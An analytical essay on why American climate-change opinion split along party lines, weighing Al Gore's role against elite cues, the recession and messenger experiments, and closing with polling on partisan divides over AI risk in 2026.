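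People who follow the news may already have firmer ideologies, and might disagree more even if they never heard a party cue. Tesler therefore looked for settings where the cues were different. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Firm ideology can't explain that, since the same kind of person later became the most doubtful. The finding is also hard to reconcile with solution aversion, because a conservative who followed politics in the 1990s would have known about carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol.

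Tesler also compared countries and found that interest in politics significantly predicted both skepticism among conservatives and belief among liberals only in the United States. This suggests that neither conservatism nor close attention to the news produces doubt about warming unless a country's politicians are fighting over it. The comparison is weak evidence about Gore in particular, since he and his opponents were all American politicians. A link can also be statistically significant in one country and just miss significance in another even if it is about the same size in both.

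The third test was a national survey experiment. Its results suggest that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. A growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about it, which makes it less likely that people simply defer to whatever Congress agrees on.

Tesler's findings about attention have the same limit as the polls, since attentive conservatives heard both Gore and his critics. His comparisons over time and between countries share this limit. His experiment is more informative because it concerned only Republican politicians, and so shows that in-group cues can move opinion with no Democrat involved. Merkley and Stecula's 2019 experiment found equal effects from Republican and Democratic cues, so the two experiments give no reason to rank out-group cues above in-group cues.

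They also suggest that Republican silence mattered. If more Republican leaders had vouched for the science in 2007, Republican voters would have heard people they trusted agree with Gore. Merkley and Stecula accept part of this in their essay, calling Republican politicians' responsibility "as much one of omission as commission".

Carmichael and Brulle's 2017 study suggests how such cues reach people who never listen to politicians directly. They built a quarterly index of concern for 2002 to 2013, similar to Brulle's earlier one, and fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which one factor can affect concern directly or through another. News coverage had an important influence, but it depended largely on elite cues and the economy. Information from scientists had no effect. On this account, political conflict partly produced the coverage that Gore attracted, so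 it would be wrong to add the two together as separate causes.

Carmichael and Brulle warn that their fullest model is probably over-fitted because it uses only 52 quarters of data, so it may describe chance patterns in those years. Weather, for example, influenced concern in this study but not in the one they published with Craig Jenkins in 2012, which covered most of the same period. According to The Journalist's Resource, the 2012 study also found that the two strongest influences on national concern were congressional Democrats' statements, which raised it, and congressional Republicans' roll-call votes, which lowered it. If Democrats had repelled more people than they persuaded, their statements should have lowered concern. But both studies measured only the national average, which could hide a backlash among Republicans.

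### The 2014 dispute over the film

In April 2014 Nordhaus and Shellenberger, the founders of the Breakthrough Institute, warned in the New York Times that a new television series on climate change, *Years of Living Dangerously*, would make the public more skeptical. They wrote that Gore's film had "contributed to public backlash and division". Joe Romm, a climate writer at the Center for American Progress who had worked with the series' producers, replied in Grist with *The brutally dishonest attacks on Showtime’s landmark climate series* (2014). He said that no polling data or scholarship supported the charge that the film "began the polarization of the climate debate", but the Times article had not made that charge.

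Romm's main evidence was a chart from McCright and Dunlap's study, which he said showed polarization jumping in 2009. As Nordhaus and Shellenberger pointed out, the chart compares liberals with conservatives. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same Gallup question grew by 10 points in the year to March 2008 and by only 2 in the year after. So the jump between the parties came a year earlier than Romm said, though chance could account for much of it. The average of Gallup's six questions fits Romm's claim better, because the gap there grew faster after 2008 than before.

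Nordhaus and Shellenberger relied on changes between 2006 and 2008 in Gallup's question about worry and three other poll results. The partisan gap on whether people were causing the warming went from 36 to 41 points in Gallup's polls and from 26 to 31 in Pew's, and Pew's gap on whether warming was a very serious problem went from 30 to 35. Increases of 5 points are within the range of chance for polls this size, and are about what two more years of the trend before the film would have produced. The divide kept widening, but these figures don't show that the film sped it up.

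Both sides also cited the 2012 study by Brulle and his colleagues, and neither used it well. Brulle told Romm that it showed polarization in Congress falling and public concern rising around the film's release. Even if that is true, neither trend measures the gap between Democratic and Republican voters. Nordhaus and Shellenberger quoted the study's conclusion that mass communication has only a minor influence on concern. But in their 2012 summary, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins called Gore's film a "notable exception" that "strongly, though briefly, boosted public concern".

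Romm also objected that Nordhaus and Shellenberger had themselves written in October 2007 that the film had "almost no impact on public opinion". They replied that they had meant it did little to make the issue more salient, and that it could still have polarized people. The two claims are compatible, but the poll figures they cited measured beliefs about warming rather than attention to it. They also compared March 2006 with March 2008, which leaves out the March 2007 peak in the share of Americans who worried a great deal.

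They said "many scholars" agreed with them, and Leiserowitz had said that people who disliked Gore disregarded his message. Nisbet (2011), in *Public Opinion and Political Participation*, discusses both partisan figures such as Gore and how people's perceptions depend on the policies on offer. Gore probably did contribute to the divide, and Romm was wrong to call the idea baseless, but nobody in the dispute measured Gore's own effect.

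### Gore's explanation

Gore blames the divide on corporate money in politics. In NPR's *20 years since its release, Al Gore talks about the evolution of* (2026), an interview for the film's anniversary, he recalled "tremendous bipartisan support" soon after the release and pointed out that John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, favored action. He said the Supreme Court's later *Citizens United* ruling, which let corporations spend without limit on election campaigns, brought bipartisanship on climate "to a screeching halt" because the fossil fuel industry could use its wealth to capture politicians.

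The Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling, in January 2010, came too late to explain most of the change among Republican voters. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who said that the effects of warming had begun fell 17 points between 2007 and March 2010, but 14 of those points were lost by March 2009. After the ruling the share rose, reaching 40 percent in 2012.

Gore may better explain the divide among politicians, but the parties in Congress had also begun to diverge long before his film. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020), in *‘Time to Wake Up’*, used a computer to sort 2,727 climate speeches from the Congressional Record by subject. Democrats and Republicans emphasized similar subjects in 1996 and increasingly different ones afterwards. A bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits had a Republican cosponsor, John Warner, but when the Senate debated it in June 2008, most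 Democrats kept quiet and opponents did much of the talking.

Gore told NPR that he had not achieved his aim of getting politicians in both parties to compete over solutions. He did not suggest that he might have been part of the reason. Years earlier, a reporter had asked a Seattle radio program, in a submitted question, whether Gore, as a "lightning rod", was partly at fault for growing doubts about climate change. The reporter describes this in InvestigateWest's *Al Gore has no apologies for his climate campaign*.

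### Climate opinion without Gore

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, is a useful comparison with Gore because few Americans know him. In 2012 he began giving a climate speech every week the Senate sat, usually to a nearly empty chamber, and he reached his 200th in March 2018. Guber and colleagues report that Whitehouse himself thought his efforts did little to change the debate. Because so few people heard him, he can't have repelled many Republicans or persuaded many people.

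Another Democrat as famous as Gore would probably have had much the same effect. Hillary Clinton was even less popular with Republicans in 2007. Obama was less disliked then, but he later asked for a climate bill as a Democratic president. Republicans turned against the Green New Deal without Gore as its public face, and Merkley and Stecula describe the parties dividing much faster over COVID-19 than over climate. Once the parties' leaders disagree about an issue, their voters evidently don't need a documentary featuring a former presidential candidate to take sides.

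Gore probably brought forward, by a year or two, attention that climate change would have got anyway. In a 2012 interview that Solving for Pattern quotes, Brulle said that the film mattered because of the "media coverage pump" it set off, not because of how many people went to see it. Without the film, there would certainly have been fewer climate stories in 2006. But the UN panel's report was due in early 2007, both presidential nominees in 2008 supported limits on emissions, and Congress took up major bills in 2008 and 2009. Floor speeches on climate peaked from 2007 to 2009, and the busiest week was the Senate's debate in June 2008.

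The early attention did not leave the public more worried for long. In March 2011, 25 percent of Americans worried a great deal about warming, down from 33 percent ten years earlier. The attention may have encouraged Democrats to attempt legislation, and the House passed a bill in 2009. Guber and colleagues think activists were wrong to believe the country had reached a "tipping point," since gasoline was near $4 a gallon and Democrats were reluctant to raise energy bills.

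Gore may also have contributed to the divide indirectly, by provoking his opponents. Brulle and Jenkins write that after the film drew wide attention, Republicans began a "drum-beat of agitation" against the issue in 2007, and public concern declined. If the film's success provoked that campaign, some of the influence of Republican leaders and conservative media was also a consequence of Gore. Frontline's *How Al Gore Galvanized a Movement* gives a different order of events, in which a backlash against climate change gained ground and then became personal because the film had made Gore the cause's public face. A quieter messenger might have avoided a campaign provoked by Gore's success, but would also have drawn less attention. If the backlash was coming anyway, Gore's opponents would have found another target.

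### Ranking the explanations

The evidence is strongest for cues from each party's own leaders and commentators. Two experiments support the influence of these cues on Republicans, and the cues explain why attentive conservatives went from trusting climate scientists to doubting them. The Republican cues include both the leaders' turn after 2008 and the earlier hostility of conservative hosts. The evidence for cues from Democratic politicians in general is nearly as strong. It consists of one experiment and a statistical link over 14 years, though much of that link may come from the Obama period.

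The recession ranks next. It explains the fall in both parties around 2008 and 2009 well, but not the lasting gap between them. Good experiments support solution aversion, but it fits the trend poorly, so it probably explains why Republicans were receptive to doubt better than it explains when they began to doubt. Organized denial is weak as a direct influence on the public. It could rank much higher if researchers showed that it influenced Republican politicians and hosts, because their cues rank first.

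Gore's personal effect has the least direct evidence. No experiment has tested how his name affects climate opinion, and Republican worry rose during the film's first year. The polls also put a rough limit on his effect. The partisan gap on whether the effects of warming had begun grew by 9 points from March 2006 to March 2008, to 34. The average gap across Gallup's six questions grew by 3 points, to 30. If Gore had caused all of that growth, he would account for between a tenth and a quarter of the 2008 gap. His share was probably smaller, since the gap was already widening before the film, and Fox and a presidential campaign were also influencing opinion. It could have been larger if his years as vice president had already put Republicans off the issue, or if linking the issue to him made it easier for Republican leaders to turn their voters against it later.

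## Whether Republican and nonpartisan messengers did better

If Republicans resisted climate warnings partly because a Democrat delivered them, the same warnings should have worked better from someone who was not a Democrat. Gore acted on that idea in spring 2008, when his nonprofit, the Alliance for Climate Protection, began a three-year advertising campaign. Some of the advertisements paired political opponents who agreed that the country should act on climate change.

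### Newt Gingrich on the sofa

The best-known pair was Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican who had been speaker in the 1990s. *Attack ad says Newt Gingrich aligned with Dems on global warming* (Moorhead, 2011) reports that Gore had asked Gingrich to take part. Sitting on a sofa in front of the Capitol, the two joked that they didn't always see eye to eye, and Gingrich said they agreed that "our country must take action to address climate change."

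Gingrich was a plausible choice for the advertisement with Pelosi. In February 2007 he had told PBS that he would "strongly support" mandatory limits on carbon emissions if they came with permit trading and tax incentives, as Jackson (2011) recounts in *Gingrich On Climate Change*. That April, in a debate with the Democratic senator John Kerry, he had agreed that the evidence justified acting urgently. The advertisement asked for less than he had already supported, and neither he nor Pelosi mentioned limits on emissions in it.

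Conservative supporters complained anyway. On April 22, 2008, within weeks of the advertisement, Gingrich assured them on his website that he didn't think there was conclusive proof of global warming, or that humans were at the center of it. Two weeks later he opposed the bill to cap emissions that the Senate was about to debate. His 2007 book had already called the human role uncertain, but the complaints gave him a reason to emphasize his doubts.

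Critics and rivals brought up the advertisement when Gingrich ran for president. In May 2011 Marc Morano, a former aide to Senator Inhofe, demanded an apology, and Gingrich's spokesman refused, according to Fox News' *Gingrich feels the heat for appearing in global warming ad with Pelosi*. By December Gingrich was calling the advertisement "the dumbest single thing I've done in the last few years". When an interviewer asked whether he meant bad politics or bad policy, he answered that Pelosi had become so "radioactive" that conservatives who saw him beside her "never heard your message". His rival Mitt Romney, asked at a town hall for his views on global warming, began, "I'm not planning on cutting an ad with Nancy Pelosi," and the crowd applauded, according to ABC News' *Romney Jabs Newt Over 2008 Global Warming Ad* (2011). A group supporting Romney accused Gingrich in television advertisements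 in Iowa and Florida of having "teamed with Nancy Pelosi and Al Gore on global warming."

Gingrich's explanation is a small example of a messenger effect, but it was also convenient because it let him disown the advertisement without saying he had been wrong about the climate. Romney's allies evidently believed the association would hurt Gingrich with Republican primary voters, though it hadn't ruined his candidacy by two weeks before the Iowa caucuses, when he was tied for the lead. The harm was clearer for Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

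I know of no study that measured the advertisement's effect on viewers. Such a study would have been a poor test of a Republican messenger anyway, because viewers also saw a Democrat and the advertisement sent them to the website of Gore's group. Merkley and Stecula's experiment, in which a cue of consensus did not polarize the parties, suggests that the format was reasonable, though a consensus between two politicians is hard to believe once one of them has withdrawn.

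### Republicans correcting a Republican

In an experiment described in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs compared several messengers using 1,338 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Everyone read a short article in which Inhofe called climate regulation "alarmist" and disputed the science. For three of the four groups, the article also included a correction giving the scientific consensus. The wording was nearly the same each time, but the correction came from climate scientists for one group, Democratic politicians for another and Republican politicians for the third. Participants then answered, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether scientists agreed that the planet was warming, whether people were the main cause, and how important the problem was.

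Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from Republicans. Republicans' advantage over scientists was largest, at up to 15 percent, on the question of how serious climate change is. On average across all participants, a correction from Democrats worked slightly better than no correction, so there was no general backlash against Democrats.

An earlier pilot with 970 people gives a clearer idea of how Republicans reacted to each source. Republicans who read only a denial rated their belief that climate change exists at 6.4 out of 10 on average. The average was 6.5 among those who also read a correction from Democrats, 7.2 with one from scientists and 7.6 with one from Republicans. In this test, the Democratic correction made little difference to Republicans' belief, but it didn't reduce it. Each group contained only about 50 Republicans, so the difference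 between scientists and Republican politicians could easily be chance. The pilot also used different quotations for different sources, a flaw that Benegal and Scruggs fixed in the larger experiment.

Democrats, too, agreed more with climate science when a Republican rather than a Democrat made the correction. A Republican in Gore's place might therefore have raised concern in both parties, which would have narrowed the partisan gap less than the response among Republicans alone suggests.

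Benegal and Scruggs suspect that Republicans who endorse climate science are persuasive because doing so is rare and can end their careers. If they are right, the career risk that helps make these Republicans persuasive also discourages others from speaking up. A tenth Republican senator to endorse the science may also persuade fewer people than the first, but Tesler's experiment suggested that skepticism would fall as more Republicans in Congress accepted the science.

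### The experiment in which every message failed

Jack Zhou's experiment, mentioned earlier as evidence that the argument alone may put Republicans off, also varied the speaker's party. In early 2014, 476 Republicans and independents who leaned Republican took part online (Zhou 2016, *Full of Hot Air*). Eight groups each read a paragraph calling for government action on climate change, attributed to a fictional former congressman who was either a Republican or a Democrat. Each paragraph made one of four arguments: that climate policy was good for free markets, that warming threatened national security, that it was unfair to future generations, or that it would worsen natural disasters. Zhou expected the first two to appeal to Republicans. A ninth group, the control, read one neutral sentence asking them to think about climate change as a political issue.

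All eight groups supported government action less than the control group did. Several of the drops were not statistically significant, but one that was came from a Republican talking about national security, the combination that should have worked best. Among the third of participants who were very interested in politics, the effects were two to three times as large. Zhou found the same pattern "regardless of the source", according to Duke University's *Polarization may cause climate communication to backfire* (2016).

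However, all eight comparisons use the same control group of about 53 people. If those people happened to be unusually supportive of climate policy, every message would have looked harmful, so the eight failures are much weaker evidence than they seem. The result for politically interested people is even less certain, because only about 18 of them would have been in the control group.

A much larger study makes a general backfire among Republicans unlikely. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes in the intended direction, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. Most of the strategies varied the wording rather than the speaker, so the study doesn't settle whether a Republican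 messenger helps.

Zhou's results may also differ from Benegal and Scruggs's because the two experiments measured different outcomes. Zhou measured support for more regulation of polluting industries, for higher taxes on them, and for government as the best way to deal with climate change. A Republican could come to believe that warming is real and still reject all three, as research on solution aversion would predict. Benegal and Scruggs also compared corrections with an unanswered denial, which left more room for improvement than Zhou's neutral sentence did.

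I think it matters most which Republican delivers the message. Benegal and Scruggs named several sitting members of Congress, and participants read in their article that Republicans had criticized Inhofe. That gave participants a cue about where part of the party stood. One obscure former congressman gives them little idea of the party's position, and a loyal Republican can dismiss him as a maverick. The words of Zhou's free-market message actually came from Inglis, whose own voters had voted him out.

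In a commentary on his results, Zhou suggested that advocates might do better to focus on Democrats and independents who did not yet treat climate change as a priority. Doing so may help pass a law, but it would also widen the partisan gap.

### Scientists and generals

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, come closest to isolating the speaker's effect, because their comparison group read the same appeal with no source. In July 2018 they gave 1,850 people on Mechanical Turk an appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy that stressed threats to either the environment or national security. Each version was attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders or climate scientists, or gave no source, which made ten groups.

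Republicans believed more strongly that climate change threatened the environment and that scientists agreed about its cause when the environmental appeal was attributed to Republican leaders. When the security appeal was attributed to those leaders, Republicans' suspicion that climate research is politically motivated fell by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale. But when the environmental appeal was attributed to Democratic leaders, Republicans became more suspicious of the research and more inclined to call climate change a hoax. This last result agrees with Merkley and Stecula's experiment and is the closest these studies come to showing a backlash against someone like Gore.

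Neither result is secure. Seven questions and eight attributed appeals gave 56 comparisons for Republicans alone. If sources made no difference, five or six of those would still have passed the loosest standard that Bolsen and colleagues used, which accepts a result that would occur by chance one time in ten. They highlight seven, but these form a sensible pattern that would be unlikely to arise by chance, with Republican leaders helping and Democratic leaders hurting.

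Attributing the environmental appeal to scientists made no clear difference for the sample as a whole. Surprisingly, attributing the security appeal to them lowered belief that climate change was happening, belief in a scientific consensus and support for new laws. Participants may have thought scientists should not be discussing war. In The Conversation's *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats*, Palm and Bolsen add that people can conflate science and politics when scientists act as advocates. Military leaders, by contrast, strengthened the belief that climate change was a security threat, whichever appeal they made.

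This doesn't contradict Benegal and Scruggs, who found that a correction from scientists did some good compared with no correction. Bolsen and colleagues compared scientists with an anonymous author making the same case, so a scientist's argument could be useful even if the scientist's name adds nothing to it. This suggests that Gore's slides might still have persuaded people if a little-known climatologist had presented them, but no more than if the presenter had been anonymous.

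### Advertisements in two districts

All these participants were paid to read a paragraph and answer questions. A 2021 study by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative-friendly speakers on people who were using the internet for other reasons. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers chose two politically competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly selected zip codes in each to receive video advertisements on Facebook, YouTube and other sites for a month in summer 2019. The speakers were Inglis; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of the Niskanen Center; and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. Keys talked about military bases and rising seas. Inglis promised "lots of jobs and lots of wealth creation", according to Grist. People in the selected zip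 codes received an average of about seven videos.

Afterwards the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas that had received the advertisements. Among Republicans, 40 percent in those areas said that global warming was real, compared with 33 percent elsewhere. Republicans in those areas were also more likely to say that people were causing it (29 percent compared with 19 percent) and to think it would harm future generations (41 percent compared with 25 percent).

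These are big differences for a month of online advertising. The survey included 540 Republicans, or about 270 per group if evenly divided, so chance could move the difference on any one question by about 8 points. Chance could therefore explain the 7-point difference on whether warming is real, but the 16-point difference on future generations is well outside that range. Randomizing by zip code leaves more room for chance than randomizing by person, because neighbors tend to resemble each other.

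The speakers seem to have raised belief among Democrats as well as Republicans, although the campaign was not aimed at Democrats. In the advertising areas, 93 percent of Democrats believed that warming is real, compared with 87 percent elsewhere. The gap between the parties was almost unchanged. On whether warming is real, it was 53 points with the advertisements and 54 without them, and on whether humans are causing it, 56 with them and 57 without.

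The study also cannot show that the speakers mattered, because it compared these videos with no videos, and nobody saw Gore or another Democrat deliver the same lines. The advertiser also aimed at conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. That excluded dismissive Republicans, who were the most likely to have disliked Gore's message.

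### Chatbots with a party

Two experiments published in 2026 used chatbots as messengers. A researcher can give a chatbot any political reputation and keep everything else about it the same, which is impossible with Gore.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to talk them out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, with a photograph of him beside Donald Trump for Democrats and beside Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

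Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the strong one. People who read the strong warning wrote longer replies and argued more, which looks like motivated reasoning. A milder warning that AI systems can be biased, which named no party, had no detectable effect.

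A hostile party label reduced the messenger's influence by about a quarter, but people still moved substantially toward its position. The experiment closely resembles one part of Gore's story. ChatGPT didn't state a party affiliation. Someone else told participants which side it was on before they heard its arguments, much as Fox's hosts did with Gore. But economic misconceptions don't divide the parties the way climate change does, and few participants had a long-standing grudge against ChatGPT like the one some people had held against Gore since the 2000 election.

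In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied the messenger's party and opinion separately. The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each chose a political issue and wrote down their opinion on it. They then discussed the issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

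The unexpected combinations changed how people felt about the parties but had no detectable effect on their positions on the issue. The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 11 percent after a conversation with an opponent who agreed with them, and by 7 percent after one with an ally who disagreed, compared with talking to an ally who agreed. A Republican chatbot that disagreed with a Republican was in roughly Gingrich's position in 2008. It mainly made people feel cooler toward their own party, which may help explain why parties punish members who disagree with their own side.

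Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. Only one effect remained. People whose own side had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own view than they otherwise would have.

### What a campaign could expect

Only the last of these experiments checked whether its effects lasted a month. Benegal and Scruggs, Zhou, and Bolsen and colleagues asked their questions in the same sitting as the message. Goldberg's team surveyed people after a month of advertisements but did not follow up later. Zhou warned that the effect of even a successful message may fade, or that the message may fail once the other side replies. Howell had already found that a cinema audience's motivation can disappear quickly.

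Survey experiments also guarantee that participants attend to the message, which a campaign can't do. Benegal and Scruggs dropped participants who couldn't say what the article was about, which is sensible for learning how people react to a message they have read. But skeptics at home can change the channel. They can also hear Morano or Romney ridicule the messenger the next day, whereas nobody in the experiments answered the Republican who spoke up for climate science.

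The largest difficulty is finding the messenger. Bolsen and colleagues could attribute an appeal to "Republican Party leaders", but an advocacy group cannot make Republican leaders sign one. The people it can recruit are more like those in Goldberg's videos, who are retired or out of office and have less of the party's authority. But an experiment in which people read a single paragraph may understate the effect party leaders could have by repeating the same message for years, and no experiment here tested that.

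Changing people's behavior is harder than changing their survey answers. None of the ten strategies that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations to environmental causes. They had first tried to replicate three of the most cited strategies and found little evidence that these persuaded anyone, which is a reason to expect other published effects to shrink when replicated.

Suppose advertisements like Goldberg's convince one in ten of the Republicans they reach, and a national campaign reaches one Republican in five. Republican belief would then rise by 2 points. If half of the effect faded within a month, the remaining 1 point would be too small for a Gallup or Pew poll to detect. It would also be much smaller than the 13-point fall that Pew had recorded by April 2008.

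## How far American opinion on AI risk divides by party

Republicans recruited to speak about climate change today address a public that took sides years ago, but Americans have had less time to divide over AI. In 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). That 3-point gap was similar to the 4-point gap on climate change in 1997.

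For several years Republicans were the more worried party. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. In 2023 the shares had been 59 and 46 percent. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, the national figure only fell from 52 to 50 percent over those two years. It was 52 percent again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), but the parties could have moved in opposite directions again without changing the average much.

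By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans on at least two questions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organization. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The same month, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

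### Why these polls do not make one trend

The questions measure different things, so the difference between a 1-point gap in June 2025 and a gap of more than 20 points 15 months later doesn't necessarily mean that the parties moved apart. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who feels a lot of both would choose the middle answer. A person can also think that AI is developing too fast and still be excited about it.

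YouGov's figure counts only people who chose a strong answer. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) counted everyone who thought AI was at least "somewhat" risky for society and found almost no difference between Republicans (84 percent) and Democrats (85 percent). Both results can be right if most people in both parties see some risk but Democrats feel more strongly about it. Similarly, the size of the partisan gap in Gallup's climate polls depended on whether "a fair amount" counted as worry.

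Small changes to a question also affect the results. In early May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Less than three weeks later, another poll by YouGov (2026) found 71 and 66 percent. Everyone in the first poll picked one of three speeds, but about one person in eight in the second was undecided, so the lower figures may not reflect a change in opinion.

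Questions that a pollster repeats in the same words are better evidence. Pew asked about confidence in the government and in companies in 2024 and again in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in late winter 2026 and re-interviewed 93 percent of them that summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov repeated its question about speed in July.

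Percentage giving each answer, Democrats first and Republicans second:

| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop) | 46, 59 (2023) | 51, 50 (2025) | −13, then +1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 54, 70 (2024) | 74, 61 (2026) | −16, then +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59, 60 (2024) | 65, 53 (2026) | −1, then +12 |
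| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77, 53 (winter 2026) | 80, 58 (summer 2026) | +24, then +22 |
| AI will be bad for the country (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 45, 38 (winter 2026) | 41, 36 (summer 2026) | +7, then +5 |
| Oppose new data centers nearby (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 57, 39 (winter 2026) | 69, 54 (summer 2026) | +18, then +15 |
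| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71, 66 (May 2026) | 68, 56 (July 2026) | +5, then +12 |

The parties changed places between 2023 and early 2026 on all three questions that span those years. Polls within 2026 show no clear movement. All three party gaps that Annenberg measured narrowed slightly, while YouGov's widened by 7 points. If each YouGov poll included about 500 people from each party, chance alone could move the gap by about 8 points.

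The 22- and 24-point gaps in September are too large to be due to chance, but they may not be new. In late winter, Annenberg had already found a 24-point gap on regulation. Only a repeat of the September questions could show whether the division is growing.

None of the repeated questions is about losing control of AI or human extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that danger and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China and others. People who agree about the danger may therefore still divide by party over what to give up to avoid it.

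### Agreement on goals, and distrust of both parties

In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and the share was similar among Democrats and Republicans. The parties also agreed about protecting American workers and promoting innovation, but disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

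A majority in each party told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans prioritized AI safety over innovation. *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

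Agreement is this broad partly because of what the polls ask. Hardly anyone opposes safety or human control, and respondents don't have to give up anything to support them. The Politico result suggests that some of the agreement would disappear if they did.

Voters also haven't decided which party to trust on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies. Voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred the Democrats by 42 to 29 percent, but the poll recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll taken two weeks before Quinnipiac's had Republicans slightly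 ahead. These two good polls probably showed different parties ahead because many people make up their minds as they answer.

The gap is much wider when a question names politicians. In its winter survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic nominee, would have handled eight issues better than Trump had. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it was more than twice the gap in the same survey on whether government had done too little. People were rating Trump and Harris as much as AI policy, but the result gives an idea of how far opinion could divide if voters came to see the issue as a contest between the two parties' leaders.

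### What Republican voters hear from their own side

The Trump administration has promoted AI through deregulation, new infrastructure and competition with other countries, and has reversed earlier federal oversight, according to The Washington Times (2026). Its record is not entirely consistent. In early 2026 Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after it refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web (2026), the administration deliberated for months and scrapped an executive order without producing a coherent framework for regulation.

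Other Republicans have openly opposed the industry. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the party's populist wing was increasingly at odds with its allies in Silicon Valley. In summer 2025, 99 senators, including nearly every Republican, voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. Senate Republicans also began investigating major AI companies over child safety.

Republican voters are getting a mixed message on AI from their leaders, as they did on climate change under George W. Bush. *Trump and AI* suggests that many of these voters haven't worked out where Trump stands. Among Republicans, 42 percent said he puts innovation first, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent weren't sure. While 77 percent approved of his work as president, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and another 42 percent had no opinion. Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved of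 his handling of AI and only 10 percent were undecided.

### What the gap seems to follow

Republicans became less concerned about AI between 2023 and 2025. A backlash against Democratic warnings, like the one Gore's critics say happened on climate change, could explain the drop, but there is no direct evidence for it. Republicans would have to recognize the warnings as Democratic, and few voters seem to connect worry about AI with either party. Republican demand for regulation also held up through the first half of 2026.

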